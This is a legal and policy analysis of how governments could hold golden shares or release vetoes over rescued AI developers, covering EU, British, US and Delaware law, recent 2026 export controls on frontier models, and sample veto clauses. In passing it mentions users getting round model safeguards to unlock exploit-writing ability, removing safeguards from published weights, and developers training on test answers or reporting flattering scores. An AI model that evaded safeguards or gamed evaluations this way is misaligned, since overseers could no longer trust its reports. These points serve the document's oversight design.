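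Even a narrow release veto would have to be compatible with the EU's AI Act of 2024, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. In the Belgian case, the Court set aside an EU directive on the gas market because the deadline for applying it had not yet passed when the Commission sued. The Court would not set aside the AI Act for Finland on that ground. According to the act's preamble, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the act explicitly authorises it. Finland would have to show that its veto dealt with a national security risk that the act did not cover, and explain why it needed this power over the rescued developer but not over its rivals.

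The Commission would probably see any of these clauses early, because it would also have to approve the rescue under the EU's state aid rules. A government could use that review to learn of any objections while it can still change the terms.

### Britain outside the EU

The Court's test stopped binding Britain when the Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020. Parliament removed investors' remaining EU treaty rights from British law at the end of 2023. A British government could now take a share like the one in BAA without showing that it was proportionate under EU law.

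British courts can still overturn a minister's refusal of consent if it is irrational, unfair or beyond the powers in the articles. The Subsidy Control Act 2022 restricts public support for a failing company that has no credible restructuring plan. In its 2020 trade agreement with the EU, Britain also made promises about how it would treat European investors, with exceptions for security, but investors cannot enforce those promises in British courts.

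Britain also has a strong fallback of the kind Werner describes. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must get clearance before taking more than 25% of a company that does certain kinds of AI work. The government can also examine purchases of assets, including software and trade secrets, and block those that threaten national security. That power has no expiry date and could cover a sale of model weights by any developer, rescued or not. It would not cover a developer's release of a model to its own customers, so a veto over releases would add more to the government's existing powers than a veto over selling the weights.

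## Finding the legal power in the United States and writing the right into the charter

A US official who wants a golden share must first find a statute that lets the government take it, though American courts do not apply the EU's proportionality test to such shares. Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress and the Constitution give them, and a company cannot supply a missing power by agreeing to a deal. If the authority exists, the government must then put the share's veto where the company's other owners cannot delete it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware company law governs that second step.

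### The statute behind the US Steel share

CFIUS reviewed Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel under Section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the committee attach conditions to a foreign acquisition that threatens national security. The golden share was one of these conditions.

The Harvard Law Review comment *Tools of Statecraft* argues that the golden share is lawful. Section 721 allows the executive branch to enforce "any agreement or condition", which is broad enough to include a golden share. The president must first find a threat to national security, but he may weigh any factor he considers appropriate, and the courts cannot review his finding. They can review the terms of the agreement, which must resolve the security concern. But the executive branch also defines that concern, so few challenges are likely to succeed, according to the comment.

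The Constitution sets some limits. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that an affected company must receive notice, the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to answer. The comment finds no sign that the government denied US Steel any of these, and no term in the golden share that infringes the company's constitutional rights. A veto over model releases could raise free-speech objections that a veto over steel plants does not.

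The argument is a persuasive prediction of how a court would rule, mainly because judges have so little to review. But nobody has tested it, since *Ralls* is the only binding decision on the limits of Section 721 and it did not involve a golden share. US Steel and Nippon Steel had little reason to sue, because accepting the share was how they got their deal approved.

Enforcement is less certain. The comment calls the government's rights enforceable, but its footnote cites Sarah Bauerle Danzman, who wrote for the Atlantic Council that the government's enforcement options are "relatively weak". The committee can fine a company that breaks a security agreement or ask a court for an order against it. It can also reopen the deal if the breach is serious and deliberate, but forcing Nippon Steel to sell US Steel would endanger the investment the government had bargained for. The vetoes were also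 written into US Steel's charter, which gave the government a second way to enforce them, under state corporate law.

### Why Section 721 does not cover a domestic rescue

Section 721 applies only when a foreign investor is involved. If the Treasury rescued an American-owned developer with American money, CFIUS would have no transaction to review.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) might be able to review the rescue if a foreign fund supplied part of the money. Since 2018 the law has also covered some minority investments, such as one that gives a foreign investor a board seat at a company that makes critical technology. CFIUS could then demand conditions before the fund invested. A rule that kept the fund's staff away from the model weights would fit the statute well, because it deals with a risk that the investment creates. It would be harder to justify a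 veto over every release to American customers under the statute, since the risk from a release would be the same if all the money were American.

On the comment's reasoning, a court might never examine that mismatch. But a government that relied on this would be basing a long-lasting veto on the nationality of a minor investor, who could also withdraw. The comment counts a company's freedom to abandon a deal as a safeguard against unwelcome conditions, but a developer that needs the money to avoid insolvency has much less of that freedom than US Steel had.

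### The dispute over the CHIPS Act

The Intel stake did not involve a foreign buyer. The Commerce Department relied on the CHIPS Act, which lets it give financial assistance for semiconductor projects and make contracts, grants and "other transactions" on terms the commerce secretary considers appropriate. The legal argument for the stake is that these terms can include a requirement to hand over shares. If Commerce may ask a grant recipient for part of a project's profits, as it did in Intel's original award, it may arguably ask for shares instead.

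The first argument against it is that the text does not mention buying shares. Congress has granted that power explicitly when it wanted to, as in 2018, when it authorised the US International Development Finance Corporation to make equity investments in projects abroad. Opponents can also cite the Government Corporation Control Act, which forbids an agency to acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" unless a law specifically allows it. This argument is weaker against a passive 9.9% stake in Intel, because Intel does not act as a government agency. It would be stronger if the state owned most of a developer and directed its work.

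Commerce's position is harder to defend because the CHIPS Act exists to get factories built, and the deal released Intel from its project milestones. Had the department kept the milestones and added shares, it could have argued more convincingly that the shares served the act's purpose. In 2024 the Supreme Court also ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, so judges must now interpret those laws themselves. Richard Paisner's lawsuit against Intel's directors and the department could produce the first ruling on Commerce's position, if the court reaches the issue.

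A win for the government would not help much with an AI developer, because the CHIPS Act funds semiconductors. Other statutes are also a poor fit. Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the president pay to expand production for national defence, and the Defense Department used it in 2025 to buy shares in the rare-earth miner MP Materials. But Congress has to keep renewing Title III, and a general rescue of a company that sells chatbots would stretch its purpose.

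### AIG and the 79.9% stake

The case of the insurer AIG is the closest American courts have come to ruling on equity taken in a rescue. On 16 September 2008, AIG was hours from bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend it up to $85 billion and demanded a 79.9% stake as part of the deal. AIG's board accepted, and a trust later held the stake for the Treasury's benefit.

The legal basis was Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which at the time let the central bank lend to almost any company in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by the insurer's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the government for about $40 billion, arguing that the power to lend at interest did not include the power to take the borrower's shares.

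In June 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler of the US Court of Federal Claims agreed that the government had taken the stake unlawfully, even though AIG's board had voted for the deal. He awarded no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders would probably have lost everything. Suppose a company's shares would be worth nothing in bankruptcy but $50 billion after a rescue. Shareholders who keep 20.1% end up with about $10 billion instead of nothing, so on this reasoning they have lost nothing, even if the government took its 79.9% unlawfully.

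In May 2017 a federal appeals court threw out the finding that the stake was unlawful. It held that the claim belonged to AIG, not to its shareholders, and AIG's board had decided in January 2013 not to sue. The appeals court did not decide whether the Federal Reserve had the power to take shares, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Paisner has sued on Intel's behalf, which may help him avoid losing for the same reason Starr did, but he still has to show that he is entitled to sue for the company.

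The AIG outcome, which often reassures governments, would protect an ordinary stake much better than a veto. The Treasury had sold its last AIG shares by the end of 2012, long before any court ruled, and it kept the money. A veto is useful only while it remains in force. If a court held in year seven that the government had never had the power to take the veto, the company could stop asking for consent. A recovered developer would also have more reason to sue than AIG had in 2013.

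The Federal Reserve could not repeat the AIG loan for one AI developer. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 limited Section 13(3) to lending programmes open to a broad group of borrowers and ruled out programmes designed to save a single company from bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve could still lend to a whole sector in a panic with the Treasury secretary's approval.

### What Congress would have to enact

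A sizeable rescue would probably need new money from Congress, so the same law could authorise the golden share. Earlier rescue laws are incomplete models. The bank rescue law of 2008 generally required the Treasury to take warrants from the listed companies it helped and to refrain from voting any shares it obtained through them. The pandemic relief law of 2020 let the Treasury take shares or warrants from airlines and other borrowers but barred it from voting any common stock it acquired. Copying either law would secure a financial return for taxpayers but would not clearly give the government power to hold a veto.

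A clause for an AI developer could read:

> In return for financial assistance to a developer, the Secretary of the Treasury may acquire shares in it, including one share whose holder may refuse consent to actions listed in the developer's charter. The Secretary may refuse consent only to protect national security or the continuity of public services. The share's powers continue after repayment until the date stated in the charter.

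The last sentence matters most if the firm recovers, because without it the developer could argue that Congress authorised the veto only to protect the loan and that the authority ended on repayment. The law would also have to define which developers qualify, bar the Treasury from transferring the share and specify how a company can challenge a refusal.

Congress should pass such a law before a crisis. In 2008, it took two weeks to pass the bank rescue after the Treasury proposed it, and the House rejected it once. A developer about to miss payroll may not have two weeks, and officials under that pressure would be tempted to stretch an old statute, as the Federal Reserve did with AIG.

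### The board's power and the Moelis ruling

Once the government has the authority, it could put its veto in the developer's charter or in a separate contract. Under Delaware law, a company's board manages its business unless the state's company statute or the charter provides otherwise. That exception does not mention contracts, and for decades the courts struck down agreements that took too much power from directors.

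In February 2024 a judge of Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, applied the rule to the investment bank Moelis & Company. Its founder, Ken Moelis, held about 6.5% of the equity and 40.4% of the votes. A contract signed one day before the shares began trading required his written approval for 18 kinds of decision, including budgets, large debts, senior appointments and most important contracts. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Laster (2024) found that the contract was part of the company's internal governance rather than an ordinary commercial agreement. He held the 18 approval requirements invalid because together they left the directors free to act only when Ken Moelis agreed.

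Commercial agreements have more freedom to restrict a board's decisions. A bank can prohibit dividends and share buybacks in its loan terms, although the board normally decides on both. A government that lends to an AI developer could therefore forbid it to sell its weights while the loan is outstanding. But the developer can end this restriction by repaying the loan, which a recovered firm will want to do.

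Laster also pointed out that the founder could have obtained most of the same vetoes lawfully through the charter. Many boards already have authority to issue preferred stock on terms they choose, and those terms become part of the charter. He wrote that the new class "could consist of a single golden share". A board with this authority can create the share without calling a shareholders' meeting, which is very useful in a rescue negotiated over a weekend. Otherwise, the shareholders have to approve a charter amendment.

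Even a charter cannot override the mandatory parts of Delaware law, such as shareholders' right to inspect the company's books. The ruling also left open whether a charter can require a shareholder's consent before the board considers a merger, so it is safer to give the golden share a separate vote after the board has approved the merger.

### How contracts regained ground

Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding Section 122(18) to the state's General Corporation Law. The section lets a company promise current or prospective shareholders that it will not take listed actions without their consent. The company must get something in return, but the board decides the minimum it must receive. A contract like the one at Moelis would now generally be valid, although the new section did not apply to lawsuits already under way.

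On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, 2026). The law firm Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) explains that the shareholder sued too late, nine years after the contract was signed, and that the court did not decide whether the vetoes were lawful.

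Timing mattered because of a distinction between void and voidable terms. A shareholder can challenge a void term at any time because it never has legal effect, but a voidable term stands until someone challenges it successfully, and a long delay can defeat the challenge. The Supreme Court held that the Moelis vetoes were at most voidable, because the company could have put the same terms in its charter. In May 2026 it also reversed a ruling against similar vetoes at the insurance broker BRP Group. Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, welcomed the new test because it spares companies the chain of problems that a void act can cause.

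These changes make a contract a reasonable second choice for a government if it also holds shares or is about to acquire them. Section 122(18) covers contracts made with shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. A government that took vetoes by contract but held no shares might have to defend them under the older rule, and the Supreme Court did not decide how that rule applies to vetoes like these.

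### Why the charter is still the better place

| | Golden share in the charter | Contract with a shareholder | Condition of a rescue loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | The board, if it can already issue such a share; otherwise the board and shareholders | The board | The board |
| When it normally ends | On the date in the charter, if any | On the date in the contract, if any | When the company repays |
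| Main remedy | A court order stopping or undoing the act | A court order or damages | Immediate repayment |

The charter also takes precedence over a contract, because under Section 122(18) a company does not have to honour a contract term to the extent that it contradicts the charter. Suppose a developer promises the Treasury by contract not to sell its main data centre without consent, and later amends its charter to require the sale. The Treasury could sue if the company had also promised not to change the charter, but it would have to win that argument first, whereas the holder of a golden share can block the amendment itself.

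A contract also makes it easier for a company to break its promise and pay damages. A court might order the developer to keep the promise, but it might instead award damages, and the public's loss when model weights go to the wrong buyer is hard to value. A developer worth $500 billion could treat a $1 billion award as part of the cost of a sale.

Charter rights are weaker once the company has dealt with an outsider. US Steel's charter describes acts without consent as void and beyond the company's powers. Under Section 124 of the Delaware Code, however, a transfer of property is not invalid merely because the company lacked the power to make it. A shareholder can ask a court to stop the transfer, and the court can set aside an unfinished contract if all the parties are before it and doing so would be fair. The court may then award the buyer compensation for its losses, but not for expected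 profits.

A judge might still treat a forbidden sale as void because it broke the charter, but a drafter should not depend on that. The government should require notice well before a sale closes, so it can go to court in time. It should also hold a share, because this part of Section 124 gives shareholders the right to sue.

### A class with one member

Delaware's class vote is the main protection against the developer's other owners amending the charter to remove the veto. Under Section 242 of the Delaware Code, even a class of shares with no voting rights under the charter gets a separate vote on any amendment that would change its "powers, preferences, or special rights" for the worse. If the Treasury holds the only share in its class, the other owners cannot abolish the veto without its consent, even if they hold a billion ordinary shares and vote unanimously. A revision of Section 242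 that took effect on 1 August 2026 left this rule unchanged.

The class vote protects only the particular rights that the charter gives to a class. In 2022 Fox and Snap amended their charters to shield senior officers from some lawsuits. Holders of non-voting shares argued that their class should have had a vote because the change took away their power to sue. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the claim in *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation* (Seitz, 2024), since the ability to sue officers was a general feature of owning shares. The court followed a 1942 case in which ordinary shareholders had no class vote on an amendment that allowed more shares ranking ahead of theirs, because their own rights stayed the same on paper.

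The charter should therefore state each veto as a right of the golden share. The June 2025 version of US Steel's charter did not clearly do this, but the later version appears to.

The Treasury could lose the vote in at least two other ways. The first concerns preferred stock, which AI developers usually issue in several series as they raise money. If the golden share is one of these series and an amendment harms all preferred stock alike, the whole class votes together. Millions of other shares could then outvote the Treasury's single share. Making the golden share its own class avoids this.

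The second is the creation of more golden shares. Delaware law normally gives a class of shares a vote before the company increases the number authorised in that class, but a charter can remove that vote, and many do. If the developer issued two more golden shares to friendly investors, the Treasury would have only one of the class's three votes. The charter should fix the number of golden shares at one and require the Treasury's own consent, as well as the class's, for any change.

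AIG's case shows how a company can get around a class vote without breaking the law. In June 2009 its ordinary shareholders voted separately on increasing the number of authorised shares, and the increase failed. At the same meeting, shareholders approved merging every 20 issued shares into one while leaving the authorised total at 5 billion. This freed billions of unissued shares, some of which the government later received. Starr called it a way to evade the class vote. Wheeler found that its main purpose was to keep AIG's share price high enough for its stock exchange listing, and Starr lost that claim on appeal too.

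A company could similarly leave a golden share's terms unchanged and move its data centres into a subsidiary that those terms do not cover. The class vote would not prevent this, so the list of reserved matters has to extend to subsidiaries. It should also cover mergers, which can remove a share without an ordinary charter amendment.

### Special rights that AI developers already have

Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, has two share classes that each consist of a single share, so a government would not be the first to hold a special share in an AI developer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes their main powers, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains when they end.

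| Holder | Class | Main power | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T, one share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No end date |
| The seven co-founders, through a company they own | F, one share | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | When fewer than three founders have belonged to that company for 90 days |
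| Employees other than the founders | E | Votes on certain limited matters | |
| Public investors | A | The remaining 49.9% of general votes | No end date |

Neither single share has any economic value, and issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. The company created the Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, to help balance profit against its public mission. Four of the Trust's five seats were filled in October, one of them by Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the AIG rescue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

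This structure would make an ordinary stake even less useful to the state. If the Treasury bought a fifth of the Class A shares, it would have only about 10% of the votes on general matters. Half of them would give it about 25%, but it still could not elect any of the directors the Trust chooses.

OpenAI's special holder is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under a restructuring that the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed in October 2025, the Foundation held about 26% of the company's equity. It can also appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards and halt a model's release. The attorneys general also secured commitments, including advance notice to Delaware of significant governance changes.

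### Where a state veto would fit

Each of these rights applies to its own decisions, and Delaware law does not rank them, so a state veto would add a condition without replacing those already in place. If OpenAI wanted to release a model, either the safety committee or the Treasury could stop it, and neither could override the other's refusal. At Anthropic, the founders could not use their 50.1% to cancel a properly drafted golden share, because the Treasury would vote as a separate class on any amendment to remove it.

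The existing holders would have more influence over whether the state got its veto at all. A charter amendment at Anthropic must start with the board, and the Trust elects most of the board's members. The amendment then needs a majority of the general votes, which the founders' share can supply alone. Unless the charter gives another class its own vote, the Trust and the founders could create a golden share for the Treasury without the support of any public shareholder. They could also refuse to create one, even if public shareholders wanted the rescue.

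The Trust would probably not get a class vote on a government veto over selling data centres. The veto would limit what directors could do, but the Trust could still elect as many of them as before, and the reasoning in the Fox and Snap case protects only that stated power. However, the Trust could block a government seat on the board if it reduced a right that belongs to Class T. For example, if the Trust elects four of seven directors and the Treasury appoints an eighth, the Trust's four are no longer a majority. The government could avoid this conflict by taking a non-voting observer's seat or by letting the Trust elect a fifth director.

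The balance of power among the private holders will also change while a long veto is in force. Once enough of Anthropic's founders have left, their share lapses and the Trust becomes more powerful. A Treasury that relied on an informal understanding with the founders would then have to deal with trustees who never agreed to it. Before paying out any rescue money, the government should get the Trust and the founders' company to approve the golden share formally and agree in writing not to use their own powers to get around it.

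## Drafting a veto over model releases

A new AI model reaches people in stages, whereas a steel plant closes on a particular day. The developer's staff use the model first, then perhaps some outside testers, then paying customers. Some developers also publish the weights. Whoever drafts a veto over "release" has to specify which of these steps needs consent.

### Choosing the trigger

| Event | Who gets the model | Can the developer undo it? | Suggested rule |
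|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff | Mostly | Notice |
| Limited release | Named testers or customers | Mostly | Consent above a set number of users |
| Public service | Anyone who signs up | It can switch the service off | Consent |
| Publication of weights | Anyone who downloads a copy | No | Consent, after stricter tests |

A veto over internal use would protect the public earliest. Thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and a model that writes the company's own software can do damage before any customer sees it. But the start of internal use is hard to define. Researchers run unfinished versions throughout training, partly to find out whether the model is dangerous, so a veto could block tests that officials want. Requiring the developer only to notify the government avoids this problem but leaves the developer free to use a dangerous model for years. A government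 that wants more control could require consent for particular internal uses, such as letting a model operate external computer systems without supervision.

The drafter also has to specify the moment from which the review period runs. Readers can easily mistake it, as President Trump's June 2026 executive order on early government access shows. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), offers the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners". King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* describes the period as 30 days before public release. If trusted partners get a model three weeks before the public, the two readings place the review period three weeks apart.

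The clause also needs to define publication. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) treats openness as a spectrum. A developer might let 500 universities download its weights under a licence that forbids sharing. Few people would call that publication, but a single leak would make the weights public. The clause should therefore cover any transfer of a usable copy of the model to an outsider, except to cloud companies that host it under agreed security terms.

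### Which models count, and when an update is a new model

A developer may release dozens of versions a year, and officials cannot study them all. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models. A golden share already covers a single developer, but its holder still has to choose which releases to examine.

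One simple measure is the amount of computing used in training. Engineers estimate it as 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that is

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would cover this model. A developer can calculate training compute before training begins, which makes planning easy. But compute is a poor guide to how much an update matters. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. An update that removes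 a model's safeguards might use less than 1%.

Tests of the model's abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, are a better trigger. The clause should compare each update with the last version that officials approved. Suppose consent is required when the test score rises by at least 5 points, and the developer issues four updates that add 3 points each. If the clause compares each update with the one before, none needs consent, although the score rises by 12 in total. Comparing them with the approved version means the second update needs consent, because the score has then risen by 6. Rolls-Royce's articles add connected sales together for the same reason.

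Developers also need to know which models a veto would cover. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified assessment of only their cyberattack and defence abilities. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that developers may therefore not know beforehand whether a model is covered. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a screen, based on computing or capability, so that developers know whether they face review. A golden share could use the same arrangement. Keeping the test questions secret also stops a developer from training its model on the answers.

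### Who decides, and what silence means

The official who decides whether to veto a release should not also assess the model's risks. In June the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of its export-control bureau, later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the department's AI testing centre, according to S&P Global.

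This separation protects a developer only if the testers are free to report what they find. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports concerns about the White House's influence over the since-renamed centre, whose officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The rescue terms could instead name an outside laboratory that the Treasury and the developer choose together before any dispute arises.

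If a developer expects a new model to earn $20 million a day, a 21-day review costs it up to $420 million, or more if customers move to a rival. A deadline much shorter than 21 days might not leave time for serious testing.

If officials miss the deadline, the developer should be free to open a paid service. It should still need permission to publish the model's weights, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes. But a US government cannot safely give itself the power to block publication indefinitely by not answering. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and to justify a ban promptly in court. If model weights count as speech, a similar rule could apply to them, so the developer needs a quick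 way to reach a judge.

### A sample clause and four tests

A clause for a rescued American developer might read:

> 1. A Covered Model is any model that scores 50 or more on the Schedule A tests, except an update that scores less than 5 points above the last version the Secretary approved and keeps the same safeguards.
>
> 2. The Company shall tell the Secretary within 7 days after its staff start using a Covered Model for anything but testing.
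>
> 3. The Company shall not let outsiders other than 200 named testers use a Covered Model, or give its weights to anyone but an approved host, without the Secretary's written consent.
>
> 4. The Secretary may refuse consent only if the Laboratory finds in writing that the release would substantially help someone carry out an attack listed in Schedule B. The Secretary may not consider the opinions a model expresses.
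>
> 5. The Secretary shall reply within 21 days of a complete request. If the Secretary does not, the Company may offer the model as a service, but may not hand over weights without a court's permission.
>
> 6. The Company may install an urgent security fix at once if it reports the fix within 24 hours.

| Case | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An update improves the model's French and moves its score from 62 to 63 | No consent needed | The developer may run the tests itself and report a flattering score |
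| Users find a way round the safeguards and the developer changes them | It installs the fix at once and reports it | It could call a major upgrade a fix |
| Staff use a model that scores 80, and nobody else does | The Secretary receives notice | The Secretary cannot stop them |
| The developer publishes the weights of a model that scores 45 | No consent needed | Outsiders can retrain it until it scores 60, and nobody can recall it |

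The last case shows a serious mistake in the draft. A score of 45 might be safe for a paid service, where the developer controls the safeguards and can watch for misuse, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards and train the model further. Before publication, the laboratory should spend a few weeks trying to do both, and the clause should use the highest score it obtains. The developer should also owe a large fixed payment if it publishes without consent, because a court order declaring the publication void would not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

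The first two weaknesses are easier to fix. The laboratory can repeat some of the developer's tests. Clause 6 can exclude any change that raises the score, and it can require ordinary consent within 21 days. Without clause 6, the developer would have to leave a known flaw in place while it waited for permission to fix it.

The veto deliberately excludes internal use. With the notice, the government would at least know that the model exists, which it would otherwise learn only if the developer volunteered the information or someone leaked it.

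### What Washington did without a share

The US government restricted two developers' releases in June 2026 without owning a share in either. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to show their models to the government early but expressly creates no licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

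Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person could use them, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The press reported that another US company had warned officials that users could get round the safeguards and use the models' full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody.

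On 26 June Commerce let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The withdrawal had lasted 19 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had satisfied the officials. Other developers could therefore learn little from the episode about what they may release.

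On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) records the company's statement that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, technology policy specialist Adam Conner calls the result "de facto" licensing and argues that the government now decides when new models may come out, although Congress never gave it that power. This fits the summer's events well, since OpenAI accepted a "voluntary" limit two weeks after its rival had lost two products. It is harder to judge whether it fits later releases, because outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers or who has access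 to it (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). On 30 October officials withheld all 60 pages of records they had found on the framework, including a seven-page text of it dated 31 July (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026).

Commerce's legal case against Anthropic's models was weak. The letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it restricted every foreign person. It also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects mainly that users receive answers but never get the weights. The export rules do not treat potential access to a technology as a release of it, which weakens Commerce's possible reply that a foreign rival might collect millions of answers and train its own model on them. Under three official opinions from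 2009 to 2014, using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give Commerce the power it seemed to assume it had.

An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. The government may argue that lifting the controls made the case moot, which would leave the legal question open. Anthropic's users lost access at once, even though the legal basis for the controls was weak.

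### What a golden share would add

| | June order | Export-control letter | Release veto in a golden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers? | Those that volunteer | The one that receives the letter | The rescued one |
| Can the government refuse a release? | No | Only to foreign persons, and the power is disputed | Yes, on the listed grounds |
| Are the criteria public? | No | No | Yes, if the charter states them |
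| What ends it? | Any president can revoke it | Commerce can withdraw it | The charter's end date, or the holder's agreement |

The most important power a veto would add is control over releases to Americans. The June letter affected American users only because Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality. If the company builds a reliable check, a second letter could leave the whole American service running. Commerce could not easily fill that gap with a general permit scheme. Just Security argues that the courts would immediately block one that had no basis in a statute.

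Agreed terms would also give the developer some protection, because it would know the grounds for refusal and the deadline before it spent money on a model. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). A golden share could meet most of that description. But it could not protect the developer from the rest of the government. Commerce could still send an export-control letter the day after the Treasury consented to a release.

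The veto's greatest drawback is that it binds only one company. If a rival releases an equally capable model a month after a veto, the public has been protected for only that month, and the rescued developer may have lost its customers. A licensing law that covered every developer would protect the public much better. A golden share makes most sense while no such law exists, or when the rescued developer is well ahead of its rivals.

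### Chinese state shares in technology companies

China is the closest example of a state holding special shares in companies whose products shape what people read and watch. These "special management shares," as officials call them, are usually 1% stakes in a subsidiary. Unlike Britain's golden shares, they carry a small economic interest.

| Company | What the state acquired | Board right |
|---|---|---|
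| ByteDance, owner of the video app Douyin | 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology | One of three directors |
| Alibaba | 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao, in January 2023 | A new director joined the board with the deal |
| Tencent | 1% of a media subsidiary, in October 2023 | Unclear |

The size of the stakes and the names of directors are well documented because Chinese companies must register them, but the purposes of the stakes are less certain. The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023) reports that unnamed people told the Financial Times the internet regulator bought into the Alibaba unit to tighten control over content on the video site Youku and the browser UCWeb. The new director, Zhou Mo, has the same name as an official at that regulator. The article also says the rights attached to many of the deals were unclear. The best evidence of a link to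 content, also cited in the article, is that China's media regulator advised state groups in 2016 to ask for a stake of at least 1%, a board seat and a right to review content.

The state's director at ByteDance is Wu Shugang, a Communist Party member. According to AsiaFundManagers, he has a say over strategy, acquisitions and the distribution of profits, and some control over content. In Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, the legal scholar Angela Zhang said the stakes in ByteDance and the social media company Sina gave the government vetoes over important decisions. Neither account describes the state using such a veto. The Edge Singapore said it was unclear how Beijing would ever use its holdings, and that the theory that they give it access to data was speculation.

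Sayari (2026), a company that sells data on corporate ownership, calls the shares an increasingly important tool of state control. That is plausible, but their effect is hard to isolate because the Chinese government can already order any of these companies to delete a video or block an app. The regulator that gives those orders also set up the fund that holds the shares, so ByteDance's obedience could come from either the shares or the regulator's existing powers.

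The 2016 advice is still a useful warning for drafters elsewhere. A state that can refuse a release for any reason can demand changes to the model's outputs, even if the terms of its veto never mention content.

### The free-speech objection

An American developer that wanted to escape a release veto could argue as follows:

1. Releasing a model, or letting it answer people's questions, is speech protected by the First Amendment.
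2. The government may not make a benefit, such as rescue money, conditional on giving up a constitutional right.
3. The veto is therefore unconstitutional.

The government could not defend itself by saying that it was acting only as a shareholder, because the Constitution still binds the Treasury when it owns shares. Challengers could also quote the White House's post about the June order, which denied that it was conducting oversight of AI models and said that such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to King & Spalding.

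#### Is a release speech?

The argument about weights usually starts with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s without an export licence. A federal appeals panel sided with him in 1999 because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the judges could decide again.

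An article in Lawfare argues that weights differ from source code because they work only as instructions for a machine. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The distinction is imperfect because researchers study weights to learn how models work, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the First Amendment question unsettled.

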